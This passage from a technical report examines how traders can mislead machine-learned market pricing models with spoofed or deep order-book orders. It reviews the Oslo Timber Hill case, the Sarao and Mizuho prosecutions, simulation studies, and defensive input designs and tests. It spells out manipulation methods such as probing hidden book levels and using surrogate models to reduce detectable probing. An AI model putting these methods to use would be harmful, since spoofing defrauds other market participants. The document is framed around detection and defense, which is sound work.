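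The main model in the 2023 version assumed that a large order always tilts the book, and an extension considered orders that might not. García Arenas's revision allows for failure in the main model. For most of the six Nasdaq stocks in the study, the conditions for manipulation still held if the order succeeded between 50% and 80% of the time, depending on the stock. For Cisco and Intel, the required success rate was 80% to 96%, because their books seldom swing from one side to the other on their own. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so an algorithm might learn to manipulate even where they are not met.

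An owner can discourage manipulation by raising the inventory penalty in the algorithm's objective. A narrow spread also reduces the incentive to manipulate. As the spread approaches zero, a market order becomes a cheap and certain way to sell, so the algorithm gains nothing by improving a limit order's chance of being filled.

The study does not show that an algorithm could learn all this by trading. García Arenas estimated the fill chances from recorded data by adding imaginary one-unit orders to the back of the queue and checking whether later trades would have filled them. Anyone with the data can do the same without placing an order. But recorded data cannot show how the market would have reacted to a large order that nobody placed, and the model assumes that reaction. The model's large orders rest at the best price. An extension with three price levels assumes that a large order tilts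 the book equally from any of them, so it does not test whether distance weakens the effect.

In one set of simulations, two algorithms kept learning while they traded against the same book. Each chose a random action with a probability that started at one and declined by 0.001% per step, so each took about 100,000 random actions in total. Two of the seven possible actions are market orders. If each order were for 100 shares and the spread were one cent, the random market orders alone would cost each algorithm about $14,000 before fees. García Arenas notes that learning in a live market is costly and that firms would realistically do most of the training on recorded data.

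In simulations based on Cisco, two algorithms each started with four units of inventory and made a decision every half-second. When they had trained separately, they completed an average of 9.4 and 8.7 manipulative sequences in 50 steps. After they trained together, one completed none and the other 14.9. García Arenas interprets this as coordination, in which one algorithm lets the other tilt the book and benefits from the result. An adversary probing such a market would see the combined behavior of both algorithms, and its estimates would go out of date as they adapted.

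### When noise defeats the adversary

The ratio of noise to effect differs greatly between assets, and *TradeGauntlet* reports both quantities for the Nasdaq stocks it measured on one day in 2012. Microsoft's mid-price moved with a standard deviation of 3.84 half-spreads a minute, or about 0.50 a second if successive moves are unrelated. The double-depth display in ABIDES changed the imbalance by 0.26. If an order's effect matched the slope fitted to Microsoft, that change would move the price by 0.12 half-spreads. The formula from the start of this section then gives about 250 probes for an 80% chance of detection. Apple was about as volatile in half-spreads, but the expected effect is only 0.005 half-spreads, so detection would take about 140,000 probes.

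This contrast is the same whether prices are measured in half-spreads or ticks, because the unit cancels out of the ratio. Both figures are probably too low, since the fitted slopes come from ordinary orders and misleading ones may move prices less. The figures also describe orders within the first three levels. The only evidence for orders further back is simulated, and it suggests an adversary would have to wait several seconds for a detectable response.

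Probing is easiest in a quiet market where a single model sets the price and always reacts in the same way. There is almost no noise, so a few orders may be enough, as they were for the Norwegian traders in the next section. Probing is hardest in a busy, volatile asset where many models react and their owners retrain them often. Hiding part of the book makes it harder still, because the adversary must also find out which levels still affect the models.

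Measuring a price response also takes much less data than measuring a profit. In ABIDES, an adversary would need about a thousand probes to detect that a display moves the price, but at least 10,000 sessions to confirm the expected gain from it. The adversary could therefore be confident that a model reacts to its orders without knowing whether the attack is profitable.

An adversary can replace much of the probing by training a surrogate model on recorded data and using real orders only to test its best candidates. That would cut the combinations of size and distance it tests from 20 to one or two, and the number of probes from thousands to hundreds. A firm that searches its order records for long runs of repeated probes could miss an adversary that did most of its learning from recorded data.

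## Legal records of traders who exploited or misled algorithms

Two Norwegian day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, worked out a live algorithm's pricing rule by trading against it, then used the rule to make money. Navinder Sarao, a London futures trader, kept large orders several ticks behind the best price for hours at a time. Neither case is a complete example of manipulating a pricing model with deep orders, because the Norwegians placed no deep orders and nobody has shown which models, if any, Sarao's orders misled.

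### How two day traders learned Timber Hill's pricing rule

Timber Hill, a unit of the US broker Interactive Brokers, ran a market-making algorithm on the Oslo stock exchange. It usually kept a buy order and a sell order in the book all day. Larsen and Veiby, who did not know each other, noticed the same flaw. Whenever somebody bought from the algorithm, it raised both of its prices, even if the trade was small and filled only part of its order. Whenever somebody sold to it, it lowered both prices.

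Norway's Supreme Court, Norges Høyesterett, in *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), divided the method into three phases. The trader first bought a fairly large block of shares at Timber Hill's normal price. A run of small purchases then pushed the algorithm's prices up. Once its buy price was high enough, the trader sold everything back to it. Here is an invented example in which each trade moves both prices by 0.10 kroner:

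| Trade | Price | Timber Hill's buy and sell prices afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 50.00 and 50.20 |
| Buy 1,000 shares | 50.20 | 50.10 and 50.30 |
| Buy 10 | 50.30 | 50.20 and 50.40 |
| Buy 10 | 50.40 | 50.30 and 50.50 |
| Buy 10 | 50.50 | 50.40 and 50.60 |
| Buy 10 | 50.60 | 50.50 and 50.70 |
| Sell 520 | 50.50 | 50.40 and 50.60 |
| Sell 520 | 50.40 | 50.30 and 50.50 |

The trader makes 250 kroner before fees. Without the four small purchases, selling the first 1,000 shares back in two halves would lose 150 kroner. The method works because ten shares move the algorithm's prices as far as a thousand do, which is an extreme version of the price response that Tsaknaki and colleagues simulated. Larsen and Veiby also used the method in reverse, selling first and buying back lower.

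Prosecutors charged Veiby with 42 instances between November 2007 and March 2008, and Larsen with 30 between January and March 2008. Veiby's gross gain was 243,000 kroner and Larsen's was 156,442, each averaging between 5,000 and 6,000 kroner an instance, though they sometimes lost money.

Larsen and Veiby needed very little probing to learn how Timber Hill's algorithm behaved. "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves," Larsen told a Norwegian newspaper, according to Information Age. The simulated markets in the previous section required hundreds or thousands of probes. Timber Hill's algorithm reacted the same way every time, and the two traders could see from the trade confirmations that they were dealing with Timber Hill. They also chose three shares that few other people traded. Kjøde (2010), in *Robotsaken*, a presentation for the Norwegian financial regulator, reports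 that three exchange members accounted for 80% to 90% of the volume in most instances. Those members were presumably Timber Hill and the two traders' brokers.

All of these trades took place at prices the algorithm quoted. The case is therefore good evidence that an outsider can learn a simple pricing rule cheaply, but it doesn't show whether deep orders can mislead a model.

### Why the Supreme Court acquitted them

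Oslo District Court convicted both men in October 2010. It gave Veiby a 120-day suspended sentence and confiscated 165,000 kroner from him, and gave Larsen a 90-day suspended sentence and confiscated 105,000 kroner. An appeal court acquitted them a year later. The prosecution appealed, and in May 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by three votes to two.

Both the majority and the minority held that the trades fell within the wording of Norway's ban on market manipulation. The small purchases gave a misleading signal about demand because they were meant to create a price swing, and the resulting prices were artificial. It made no difference that the trades were real and could lose money.

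The majority acquitted the two men because Norwegian law lets a court exempt conduct that the legislature did not mean to punish. Expert witnesses had testified that the market generally accepted this kind of trading. The men had acted openly and on a small scale, and they had usually bought only some of the shares on offer. According to the experts, if they had bought all of them, other traders would have taken it as a sign that the price was too low, but the partial purchases did not send that signal. Timber Hill had also stopped adjusting its prices in this way, which removed an inefficiency from the market.

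The majority added that a firm may reasonably choose a simple program and accept that some counterparties will profit from it, because a better program could cost more than the losses. The judges were reluctant to use criminal law to stop other investors from adapting to such a program. They reached their conclusion with some doubt.

Judge Tønder, for the minority, answered that a human trader who kept losing money this way would soon change behavior. The program would keep trading the same way until its owner noticed, which is why the two men could continue for months. He also doubted that only Timber Hill was affected. The head of derivatives at the bank DnB NOR had contacted the exchange several times, and swings in one of the shares had affected the prices of the bank's derivatives.

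The acquittal would do little to help a trader who placed misleading deep orders, because such orders give every other trader a false signal. The court also applied rules based on a 2003 EU directive, which the Market Abuse Regulation has since replaced.

### Sarao's layered sell orders

Sarao traded E-mini S&P 500 futures, contracts on the US stock index, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. A tick in this market is a quarter of an index point, or $12.50 a contract, and traders can see ten price levels on each side of the book. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, described his method in its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015).

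In June 2009, Sarao asked for changes to a commercial trading program. He wanted it to cancel an order if the market came close, if too few other orders stood in front of it, or as soon as any part of it traded. The first two functions lower the chance of a fill, and the third limits the loss if a fill occurs. In November he wrote that the finished version had always kept sell orders 3, 4, 5 and 6 price levels away from the best price.

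The program usually kept four to six sell orders in the book, one tick apart, and moved them together whenever the market moved. On 4 May 2010, for example, the best sell price was 1172.50 when Sarao placed four orders of 600 contracts each at prices from 1173.25 to 1174.00. The nearest was three ticks, or about 6 basis points, behind the best price. Over the next twelve minutes the program changed the price of each order 152 times. Sarao then cancelled all four orders before any contracts had traded.

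The CFTC compared his layered orders with other traders' orders on twelve days that it chose as examples:

| | Sarao's layered orders | Other traders' orders |
|---|---|---|
| Average size | 504 contracts | 7 contracts |
| Average number of changes per order | 161 | Fewer than 1 |
| Cancelled without any fill | Over 99% | Under 49%, for orders of similar size |

The constant changes kept the orders at a distance and also made them even less likely to fill, because an order that moves to a new price normally joins the back of the queue there. A moved order would also look much like a new one to a model that reads the stream of messages, so Sarao's program could have continued to influence such models as well as those that read snapshots.

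On many occasions his orders made up about 20% of the displayed sell size, and sometimes as much as 40%. If the rest of the book was balanced, those percentages imply unweighted imbalances of −0.11 and −0.25.

Besides layering orders deep in the book, Sarao placed orders of 188 and 289 contracts by hand, usually one to three ticks from the best price, and cancelled most of them within two seconds. About 5% of these at least partly filled, compared with under 1% of the layered orders, even though the layered orders stayed in the book for minutes. At other times he briefly displayed 2,000 contracts at the best price. These figures fit the theory's trade-off in how far from the best price to place orders.

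On 4 May, Sarao bought and sold 65,015 contracts and made $876,823, or $13.49 per contract, which is slightly more than one tick. A trader could earn about that much by buying and selling with limit orders when the spread is one tick. Tao and colleagues' model suggests that such round trips would seldom be profitable with market orders. The CFTC did not say how much of the profit Sarao would have made without layering.

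The complaint alleges that the price typically fell while Sarao's program was on and rebounded once it was off. In the first run on 6 May 2010, the price fell 0.39% in six minutes. Sarao bought more contracts than he sold during that run, so his own trades do not explain the fall. News or selling by other traders could explain it, and the complaint does not compare these minutes with similar ones when the program was off.

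Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, according to a Reuters story in the South China Morning Post, *Flash crash trader whose bogus deals helped wipe US$1 trillion*. He also admitted the CFTC's allegations, according to the regulator's *Release Number 7486-16* (2016). Hedgeweek reported that a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. Because he settled, no trial tested the evidence on how far his orders had moved prices.

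### Did he help cause the crash of 6 May 2010?

On that day, known for the "flash crash" in US shares and futures, Sarao's program ran continuously from 11:17 a.m. to 1:40 p.m. Chicago time. It displayed 3,000 contracts at first and 3,600 from about 1:13 p.m., which was 20% to 29% of the sell side. The futures price fell 3.6% over that period. It then fell another 3% between 1:41 and 1:44 p.m., and 1.7% in fifteen seconds at 1:45, before recovering within minutes.

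The CFTC argued that Sarao contributed to the crash. By 1:40 p.m. his layered orders were almost as large as the entire buy side of the book. A preliminary official report had found that an imbalance between sell and buy orders helped cause a sudden loss of liquidity, leaving too few orders to absorb large trades. Lofchie reported in *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao* that the CFTC also submitted a statement by Terrence Hendershott, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who concluded that the layering program was active during the crash and contributed to it.

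A legal commentary on the case, FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case*, argues instead that Sarao's conduct did not cause the crash, because he was doing on 6 May what he habitually did. The CFTC's count of at least 442 trading days on which he used the program supports the premise. The timing also supports this view, since Sarao switched the program off a minute before the steepest fall began. According to the CFTC, the price usually rebounded after he switched it off, but on 6 May it collapsed.

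He may still have contributed to the fall despite the timing. He kept placing the smaller orders by hand until about 1:45 p.m., and two hours of apparent selling pressure could have driven buyers away before the program stopped. The evidence suggests his orders more likely helped make the market fragile than directly caused the fall, but the public record does not show how much they added to it.

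The exchange wrote to Sarao the same day to remind him that traders must enter orders in good faith, Treasury & Risk reported in *Trading Abuses Go Unpunished* (2015). The CFTC gave examples of his layering up to March 2014.

### The Mizuho traders

*Jorge Lopez Gonzalez & Ors v The Financial Conduct Authority*, a UK Upper Tribunal judgment from July 2025, also describes large orders behind the best price. The case concerned three traders at Mizuho International who dealt in futures on Italian government bonds in June and July 2016. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a financial regulator, accused them of displaying orders for at least 200 contracts while they tried to fill smaller orders on the other side of the book.

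According to the FCA, the three Mizuho traders placed only 1.9% of their large orders at the best price, while other firms placed 80% of theirs at that price or better. The three cancelled 98.5% of their large orders before any part had filled, compared with 28% for the other firms. The FCA argued that the traders usually chose prices close enough to the best price for others to see the orders, but too far from it for a trade to be likely.

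The Upper Tribunal rejected all three traders' explanations and found that they had deliberately and dishonestly abused the market. It set penalties of £223,400, £100,000 and £57,600. Clifford Chance's *Upper Tribunal decision in Urra, Lopez, Sheth v FCA* (2025) recounts that one of the traders, Jorge Lopez Gonzalez, said he placed orders away from the best price because he expected clients to want bonds and was trying to buy futures in advance at an attractive price. A patient buyer would also place orders there, so an order's distance from the best price is weak evidence of manipulation on its own.

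The FCA also reported that 95% of the smaller orders' total volume filled before the traders cancelled the large ones. This is weaker evidence that the method worked, because the FCA picked the 233 episodes partly on the basis that the smaller orders mostly filled before the cancellation, which made a high rate almost guaranteed.

A more recent case involved orders at the best price rather than deep in the book. Mingran Wang, a hedge fund founder, pleaded guilty in June 2026 over a scheme with more than 3,000 instances of spoofing, according to Sullivan & Cromwell (2026). The SEC's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) describes an example in which he repeatedly offered 100 shares below the best sell price, lowering that price from $7.38 to $7.04, and then bought 4,400 shares at about the new mid-price. Removing deep levels from a model's inputs would not protect against this, because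 the orders change the best price itself.

### Which models did these traders mislead?

There is no known public case in which a machine-learned pricing model was proven to be the target. The case involving Timber Hill's algorithm comes closest, since the court identified the algorithm and established how it responded, but it followed a preprogrammed rule. In Sarao's case, the CFTC alleged that many firms used automated systems that looked for order imbalances, but it did not name a firm, describe a model or link any of his fills to a change in a model's forecast. The Mizuho case also concerned the effect on "other market participants" in general.

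This gap in the legal record is weak evidence that learned models are safe. The laws used in these cases do not require regulators to show whose model reacted. A firm that lost money would have to reveal how its model works to show that the orders had misled the model, and it may never have connected the loss with a cancelled order.

Public cases also include only traders who were caught. Sarao's program and the Mizuho traders left long runs of unusually large orders, which stand out in exchange records. Smaller, less regular orders would be harder to find. At least one offender had thought about this. Mingran Wang wrote in notes to himself that he should vary his trades and make them less often, even if that reduced his profit.

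## Tests of feature design: which depth inputs to keep

The owner of a pricing model rarely knows who placed an order or why, but can choose which parts of the order book go into the model. A series of simulations that began at the University of Michigan tests several of these choices against a spoofer. Wang and Wellman built the first version of the simulated market in 2017. Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman then added an exchange that hides part of the book in *A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation*. The 2021 article by Wang and colleagues extends and replaces the earlier papers.

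### Traders who ignore the book and traders who learn from it

In the simulation, 28 or 65 traders exchange one asset over 10,000 time steps. The asset's underlying value averages 100,000 ticks, and random shocks push it away from that average. Each trader arrives about once every 200 steps, makes an imprecise estimate of the value, and replaces its old order with a new one for a single unit.

Some traders ignore nearly all of the book. A buyer of this type bids its own valuation minus a random profit margin, unless the best price already gives it enough of that margin. Other traders learn from the orders placed during the last two to eight trades. A learner that wants to buy estimates its chance of success at price P as

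(T + A) / (T + A + R),

where T is the number of remembered buy orders at P or lower that traded, A is the number of sell orders at P or lower, and R is the number of buy orders at P or higher that did not trade. It then bids the price at which this chance, multiplied by the gain from buying at that price, is highest.

From step 1,000, the spoofer keeps an order to buy 200 units one tick behind the best buy price. One side of the book normally holds about 12 units in the smaller market and 30 in the larger one. The order never trades, so it adds as many as 200 units to R at every price up to its own. If T + A is 8 and R is 2, the chance of success is 80%, and adding 200 to R cuts it to 8/210, or about 4%. The chance doesn't change at prices above the order, so learners bid there, the best price rises, and the spoofer moves its order up to stay one tick behind.

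*Explaining Agent-Based Financial Market Simulation* (2019) emphasizes that the formula estimates whether an order will trade and does not forecast prices. A learner is therefore only a rough stand-in for a pricing model, although both infer what other traders want from displayed orders.

### What spoofing costs the learners

Wang and colleagues ran 20,000 pairs of simulations for each setting, with the same arrivals and valuations in both runs of a pair but a spoofer in only one. With 28 traders, spoofing reduced the learners' combined gain from trading by 184 ticks on average, while the combined gain of the traders who ignored the book rose by 19. With 65 traders, the learners' gain fell by 238 ticks and the others' rose by 40. All traders together earn roughly 18,000 ticks in the smaller market and 43,000 in the larger one, so the learners' loss was at most about 1% of the total.

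A manipulator that bought one unit, spoofed for 1,000 steps and then sold it made 206.1 ticks in the smaller market, compared with 201.8 when it waited without spoofing. In the larger market it made 50.5 ticks with spoofing and 46.3 without. Most of its profit came from buying low and selling high. A real spoofer would earn less because it would risk unwanted fills, whereas in the model, the spoofer could avoid them by replacing its order instantly whenever the best price changed.

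When the traders could change strategy in response to spoofing, fewer of them chose to learn from the book, but in most settings some still did. In a 65-trader market with medium shocks, for example, the share of learners fell from 56% to 52%. The traders' combined gain there was about 42,600 with spoofing and learners, and 39,600 in a market where nobody could learn. They would have lost far more by giving up the book than they lost to the spoofer. But in a market with small shocks and very imprecise private estimates, traders did about as well without learners.

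### Ignoring one price level

The first defense lets learners leave one price level out of their memory. The table shows average payoffs in ticks for markets with 64 traders. The last three rows show how much more the manipulator earned with spoofing than without it.

| | Small shocks | Medium shocks | Large shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner using all levels | 658 | 655 | 649 |
| Learner ignoring the best prices | 650 | 645 | 641 |
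| Learner ignoring the second level | 658 | 655 | 649 |
| Learner ignoring the third level | 658 | 655 | 649 |
| Gain from spoofing behind the best price | 42 | 61 | 42 |
| Gain from spoofing behind the second level | 11 | 17 | 11 |
| Gain from spoofing behind the third level | 5 | 4 | 15 |

In markets without spoofing, ignoring the best prices lowers learners' payoffs by 1% to 2%, while ignoring the second or third level does not measurably lower them. Since the misleading order normally rests at the second level, that is the level to ignore. When learners ignored it, their payoffs under spoofing rose and the price distortion nearly disappeared. In a further test, traders could choose whether to ignore the first or second level, and spoofing no longer significantly reduced their combined gain.

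The manipulator in that test did not respond by moving its order. According to the table, moving back one level would have left it with about a quarter of its gain. (Of the six gains from further back, only the 11 with small shocks and the 15 with large shocks differ significantly from zero at the 1% level.)

That protection comes partly from the learner's formula, in which an order discourages only bids at or below its own price and so has less effect further back. With a model based on unweighted imbalance, an adversary could move the order from the second level to the third and lose nothing. The owner would then have to drop every level behind some cutoff. That may reduce accuracy more than the table suggests, because adjacent levels contain overlapping information, and removing just one is harmless if its neighbors can replace it.

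### Correcting the price for expected bias

Another defense keeps the whole book but adjusts the price the learner calculates. If spoofers push prices up, a buyer might bid a little less than the calculated price. In the simulations, this usually lowered learners' payoffs by a lot because they missed trades.

Bidding more aggressively worked better. Learners who moved their price by a random amount of up to 10, 20, 40 or 80 ticks in the other party's favor traded sooner and generally earned more, with or without a spoofer. Prices still jumped when spoofing began, but the effect faded faster, perhaps because the extra trades gave learners better information. Wang and colleagues conclude that the adjustment makes learners more competitive but may not address manipulation directly. The best combination was this adjustment plus the option of ignoring the second level, which kept combined gains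 in roughly the same range whether or not anybody spoofed.

A fixed correction also works poorly for a pricing model. Suppose spoofing raises the model's fair price by one tick 5% of the time, so the average bias is 0.05 ticks. Subtracting that average leaves an error of 0.95 ticks during every attack and creates an error of 0.05 ticks the rest of the time.

### An exchange that hides the best prices

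An exchange can also limit what everyone sees. Wang and colleagues tested a design in which the exchange hides the best one, two or four price levels on each side but still publishes every trade immediately. To be visible, a misleading order must then rest behind the hidden levels, where it influences learners less. In this test, the manipulator chose whether to spoof, and the traders adapted. The table gives a range where the simulations settled into more than one stable outcome.

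| Shocks | Levels hidden | Probability of spoofing | Traders' combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | 100% | 41,793 |
| Small | 1 | 0% | 41,948 |
| Small | 2 | 0% | 41,894 |
| Medium | 0 | 100% | 41,753 to 41,777 |
| Medium | 1 | 0% to 71% | 41,890 to 42,033 |
| Medium | 2 | 90% | 41,823 |
| Large | 0 | 100% | 41,710 |
| Large | 1 | 0% or 100% | 41,192 to 41,593 |
| Large | 2 | 100% | 41,211 |

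Hiding one level helped by less than 1% when shocks were small or medium. When shocks were large, it did more harm than the spoofer, because hidden orders were often out of date by the time they became visible. Hiding four levels when shocks were large drove out all the learners.

A spoofer can try to uncover the hidden levels with probes. It places a one-unit buy order slightly above the best visible price. If the price is high enough, the probe takes a hidden place and pushes the lowest hidden level into view. The spoofer then puts its misleading order right behind that level. When it raised the price one tick at a time, it needed between 5 and 19 attempts per time step to earn more than it did without probing. With eight-tick increments, it needed one to three attempts in half the cases, and in the other half no number of attempts was enough. Larger increments also led to more accidental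 trades.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the effort and risk of probing generally exceed the gains. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because a probing spoofer often earned more with enough attempts. The conclusion depends on assuming that rapid order traffic is impractical or too conspicuous, although the model otherwise lets the spoofer react infinitely fast.

Hiding the front of the book would also be the wrong fix for a model that weights deep levels as heavily as near ones, because it would remove the inputs that are riskiest for a manipulator to influence and keep those that are safest to influence.

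### How liquidity changes the result

Gu and colleagues added a market maker to a similar simulation to see which markets are most vulnerable to spoofing. The market maker posted eight buy and eight sell orders around the asset's value. They varied the gap between its buy and sell orders and the spacing within each group to create nine markets, from very liquid to very illiquid. Each market had 12 learners and 12 traders who ignored the book. The spoofer placed a misleading buy order for 200 units and a genuine sell order for one unit.

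In the most liquid market, the mid-price hardly rose, and the spoofer did best by asking only 10 ticks more than its estimate of the asset's final value and selling often. In the least liquid market, it could ask 140 ticks more than its estimate and sell less often, at a much higher profit per sale. Genuine sell orders near the asset's value protect learners by increasing A in the learner's formula, which makes low bids look more likely to succeed, and by undercutting the spoofer's own sell order.

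One of the three spoofing strategies left learners better off in all but the least liquid markets. It always offered to sell at just one tick above the estimated value, and learners gained more from these low prices than they lost to its misleading order. The learners' losses therefore depend on how the spoofer takes its profit as well as on how far it moves the price.

Updating orders faster helped the spoofer most in liquid markets. A spoofer that updated every 50 steps on average earned more than one that updated about every 167 steps, by 35% in the most liquid market but only 13% in the least liquid. These results give a model's owner a reason to be stricter about depth inputs for thinly traded assets. They do not show that a liquid asset is safe, because all the misleading orders in the study rested one tick behind the best price.

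### What a designer can change

A model's owner can do more than keep or drop a level of the order book. Researchers have tested some of the options below against deliberately misleading orders, while the case for others rests mostly on reasoning.

| Change | Benefit | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce weight with distance | Deep orders must be larger | Loses some information from deep levels | Reasoning, plus simulated spoofing against learners that ignore one level |
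| Cap the size counted at each level | One huge order has little effect | Large genuine orders count for less | Reasoning, plus simulated spoofing with different order sizes |
| Count only orders that have rested for a time | Brief orders have no effect | Slower forecasts, and needs data on individual orders | Reasoning |
| Use executed trades | Unfilled orders have no effect | Loses all information from resting orders | Reasoning |
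| List sizes by price instead of by level | Small orders cannot displace genuine ones | A larger input | Tested with deliberately placed minimum-size orders |
| Train on disturbed books | The model may learn to discount unusual sizes | May weaken its response to genuine orders | Tested with random noise |

Giving deeper levels lower weights by distance pushes the adversary towards the front of the book, where its order is more likely to fill. The weights do not stop an order one tick behind the best price, where all the Michigan spoofers did best. The owner should measure distance in ticks, because if distance is a count of occupied levels, an adversary can fill empty prices with one-share orders and push genuine orders into levels with lower weights.

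**Caps on size.** If the model counts at most 200 shares per level, an order to buy 500 shares at 9.97 in the example book raises the unweighted imbalance to 0.09 instead of 0.33. The adversary can get around the cap by placing four orders of 100 shares, one at each level behind the best price, which bring the imbalance to 0.29. If the model also uses weights that halve at each level, the imbalance falls to 0.19, and more than half of the remaining effect comes from the order at the second level.

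Simulations in Byrd's *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) give the cap some indirect support. In them, ten fast traders forecast short-term price moves from the order book's imbalance, and 1,000 other traders did not. Larger misleading orders harmed the ten more, up to a limit, and smaller orders earned the spoofer less. A cap would help only if it were below that limit. If the owner sets the cap as a multiple of the usual size at a level, the owner should calculate the usual size over weeks, because Sarao's orders stayed in the book for hours at a time.

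**Resting time.** A model that ignored orders younger than one second would have been unaffected by the alleged 0.6-second spoofing episode described earlier. It would still have counted Sarao's orders, unless the clock restarted whenever an order changed price. On 4 May 2010 his program moved each order about once every five seconds, so a ten-second rule with a restarting clock would have excluded most of that activity.

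A one-second minimum age would remove nearly everything Fabre and Challet's network uses, because the network relies on orders less than a second old. A time rule is also weakest against deep orders, which are the least likely to be filled and so can be left in place at little risk. A milder rule that increases an order's weight gradually may not be enough either. The Michigan learners already do this, counting an unfilled order in full only after 200 steps. Yet a 200-unit order counts as ten units after ten steps, almost as much as one whole side of the smaller market normally holds.

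**Executed trades.** An order that never fills cannot affect a model that uses only trades. To mislead such a model, the adversary has to trade, which usually means paying the spread and fees. The model must still weight trades by size, or it will have the same flaw as Timber Hill's algorithm. A quiet asset, though, may have too few trades for a forecast every second.

Net order flow is a possible compromise. *StochLOB* uses this kind of input, which totals order changes over ten-second intervals, counting added buy orders and removed sell orders as positive and the reverse as negative. If an adversary adds 500 shares to an existing price level and cancels them within the same interval, the two changes sum to zero. A buy order that stays longer counts as positive in one interval and negative in a later one, so the adversary still controls the input until it cancels the order.

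### Listing the book by price

The earlier attack with one-share orders worked because the usual input lists the ten nearest occupied levels. In their follow-up, Wu and colleagues tried two other layouts. One lists the size at every tick within 20 ticks of the mid-price, including empty prices. The other lists the cumulative size from the mid-price out to each tick. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after the researchers filled the empty prices on both sides.

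| Model | Ten-level list | Size at each tick | Cumulative size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 53.0 → 49.4 | 59.6 → 59.6 | 54.2 → 54.2 |
| Feed-forward | 60.1 → 50.3 | 69.5 → 69.5 | 71.3 → 71.3 |
| Recurrent | 70.7 → 57.8 | 75.2 → 75.2 | 77.5 → 77.5 |
| Convolutional | 77.3 → 51.4 | 77.8 → 77.8 | 78.8 → 78.8 |

(The convolutional row compares two different networks, because DeepLOB accepts only the ten-level list.)

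The new layouts removed the weakness and also improved accuracy on the original data, so this defense appears to have almost no downside. In an example from the paper, four one-share orders change the level-based inputs by a total of nearly 400 but the tick-based inputs by only 4. However, all the added orders were the minimum size. An order for 5,000 shares would change the tick-based input by 5,000, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the models' output would be unaffected.

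### Training on disturbed books

An owner could also add misleading orders to the training data while leaving the recorded outcomes unchanged. The data would then contain many large deep orders that no price move follows, so the model should learn to respond less to them. In adversarial training, a program searches in each round for the affordable order that most changes the current forecast, then trains the model on it. The model becomes less sensitive to the kinds of orders the search covers, but may also respond less to genuine orders.

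The robust training in *StochLOB* adds random noise to Coinbase data from June and July 2026 and does not include an adversary. The classifier forecasts from clean inputs even during training. The noisy copy of the data only trains a second output, which shares the network's earlier layers with the classifier and learns to remove the noise.

This helped in turbulent markets. In the 10% of test periods with the most abrupt jumps, the best version scored 0.637 on forecasts 1,000 seconds ahead, while the same network trained with ordinary noise scored 0.567. Scores are F1 averaged over the three classes. Across all test periods at that horizon, a simple linear model had the highest average score, 0.569.

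Those gains are weak evidence of resistance to manipulation. Each input consists of 1,860 numbers, and the noise is equally strong in every direction, so typically only about 2% of its length lies along any one direction an adversary might choose. The change made by a misleading order can lie entirely along that direction. The models that Nehemya and colleagues attacked, for example, withstood random changes but not chosen ones of the same size. The same patterns also fooled several types of network, so replacing one network with another, or averaging several, may give little protection if they all use the same inputs. *StochLOB* proposes replaying real, one-sided order book shocks in future training, which would be closer to an attack than random noise is.

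### A level-by-level test before deployment

A model's owner can use recorded data to test which depth inputs are worth their risk. For each level of the order book, the owner measures how far an added order moves the model's output and how much accuracy the model loses without that level, then compares the two.

1. Take recorded books from a period that the model did not train on, including both calm and volatile days.
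2. At each level and on each side, add an order of one, five and twenty times the usual size there. Keep it in the data for a realistic time, such as half a second and ten seconds, and recalculate every input that depends on it. For a model that uses individual messages, insert a submission and a later cancellation.
3. Record the average and the largest changes in the output, and how often the added order would have caused a trade or a new quote.
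4. Retrain the model without each level and measure its accuracy on the same books. Setting the level to zero without retraining would exaggerate the loss, because the model has never seen such inputs.
5. Plot one point per level, with lost accuracy on the horizontal axis and the change in output on the vertical axis.

Here is an invented result for an order of five times the usual size:

| Level | Change in forecast (half-spreads) | Accuracy lost without the level (percentage points) | Decision |
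|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.9 | Keep, with a cap |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.5 | Keep, with a cap |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.1 | Drop |
| 8 | 0.03 | 0.1 | Keep |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.0 | Drop |

The tenth level is the easiest to drop because it adds nothing to the forecast and gives an adversary the most influence at the least risk. The second level is a harder decision because it is useful but sensitive. A misleading order there is more likely to fill, so the owner should estimate that chance from the same records before deciding how strict the cap must be.

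The accuracy losses will be small and hard to measure. Estimating one model's accuracy with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes up to 250,000 independent test cases, though comparing two models on the same cases takes fewer. The owner should retrain each version several times, because random differences between training runs can be larger than the effect of removing one level. The owner should then test removing all the candidate levels together, because levels with overlapping information can each look dispensable when removed alone.

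The vertical axis shows the effect of one simple order, but an adversary may cause a larger one. The owner should therefore repeat the test with several layered orders and with optimized order sequences. The owner should compute some of these sequences on surrogate models, as Goldblum and colleagues did.

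## Tests of order-flow monitoring and order limits

Testing a model before deployment shows how it would respond to a misleading order, but someone still has to notice when a trader places one. How well they can do this depends on which orders they can see and whether they know who placed them.

### Who can see which orders

| Observer | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Every order in its own book and the account behind it | Orders on other exchanges, or any firm's forecasts |
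| Broker | Its own clients' orders on every exchange they use | Other brokers' clients |
| Model's owner | Anonymous orders, plus its own forecasts and trades | Who placed an order, or whether two orders came from the same trader |
| Public | Prices and traded volume | Most unfilled orders |

Knowing who placed each order helps detect misleading orders, because a misleading order looks ordinary on its own. An exchange can link it to the same trader's fill on the other side of the book and to the cancellation that follows. Fabre and Challet, who had only anonymous data, point out that a market maker may already have sell orders in the book when it places a misleading buy order, and the data doesn't show that these orders belong to the same trader.

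Exchanges do not open their surveillance systems to outsiders, so researchers cannot check how accurate they are. In *AIMM-X*, Neela (2026) therefore builds a monitor from daily prices and measures of public attention. It flagged 233 periods in 24 stocks during 2024 as candidates for human review. This approach is little help in detecting deep orders that never trade, because they affect daily prices only through any price move they cause.

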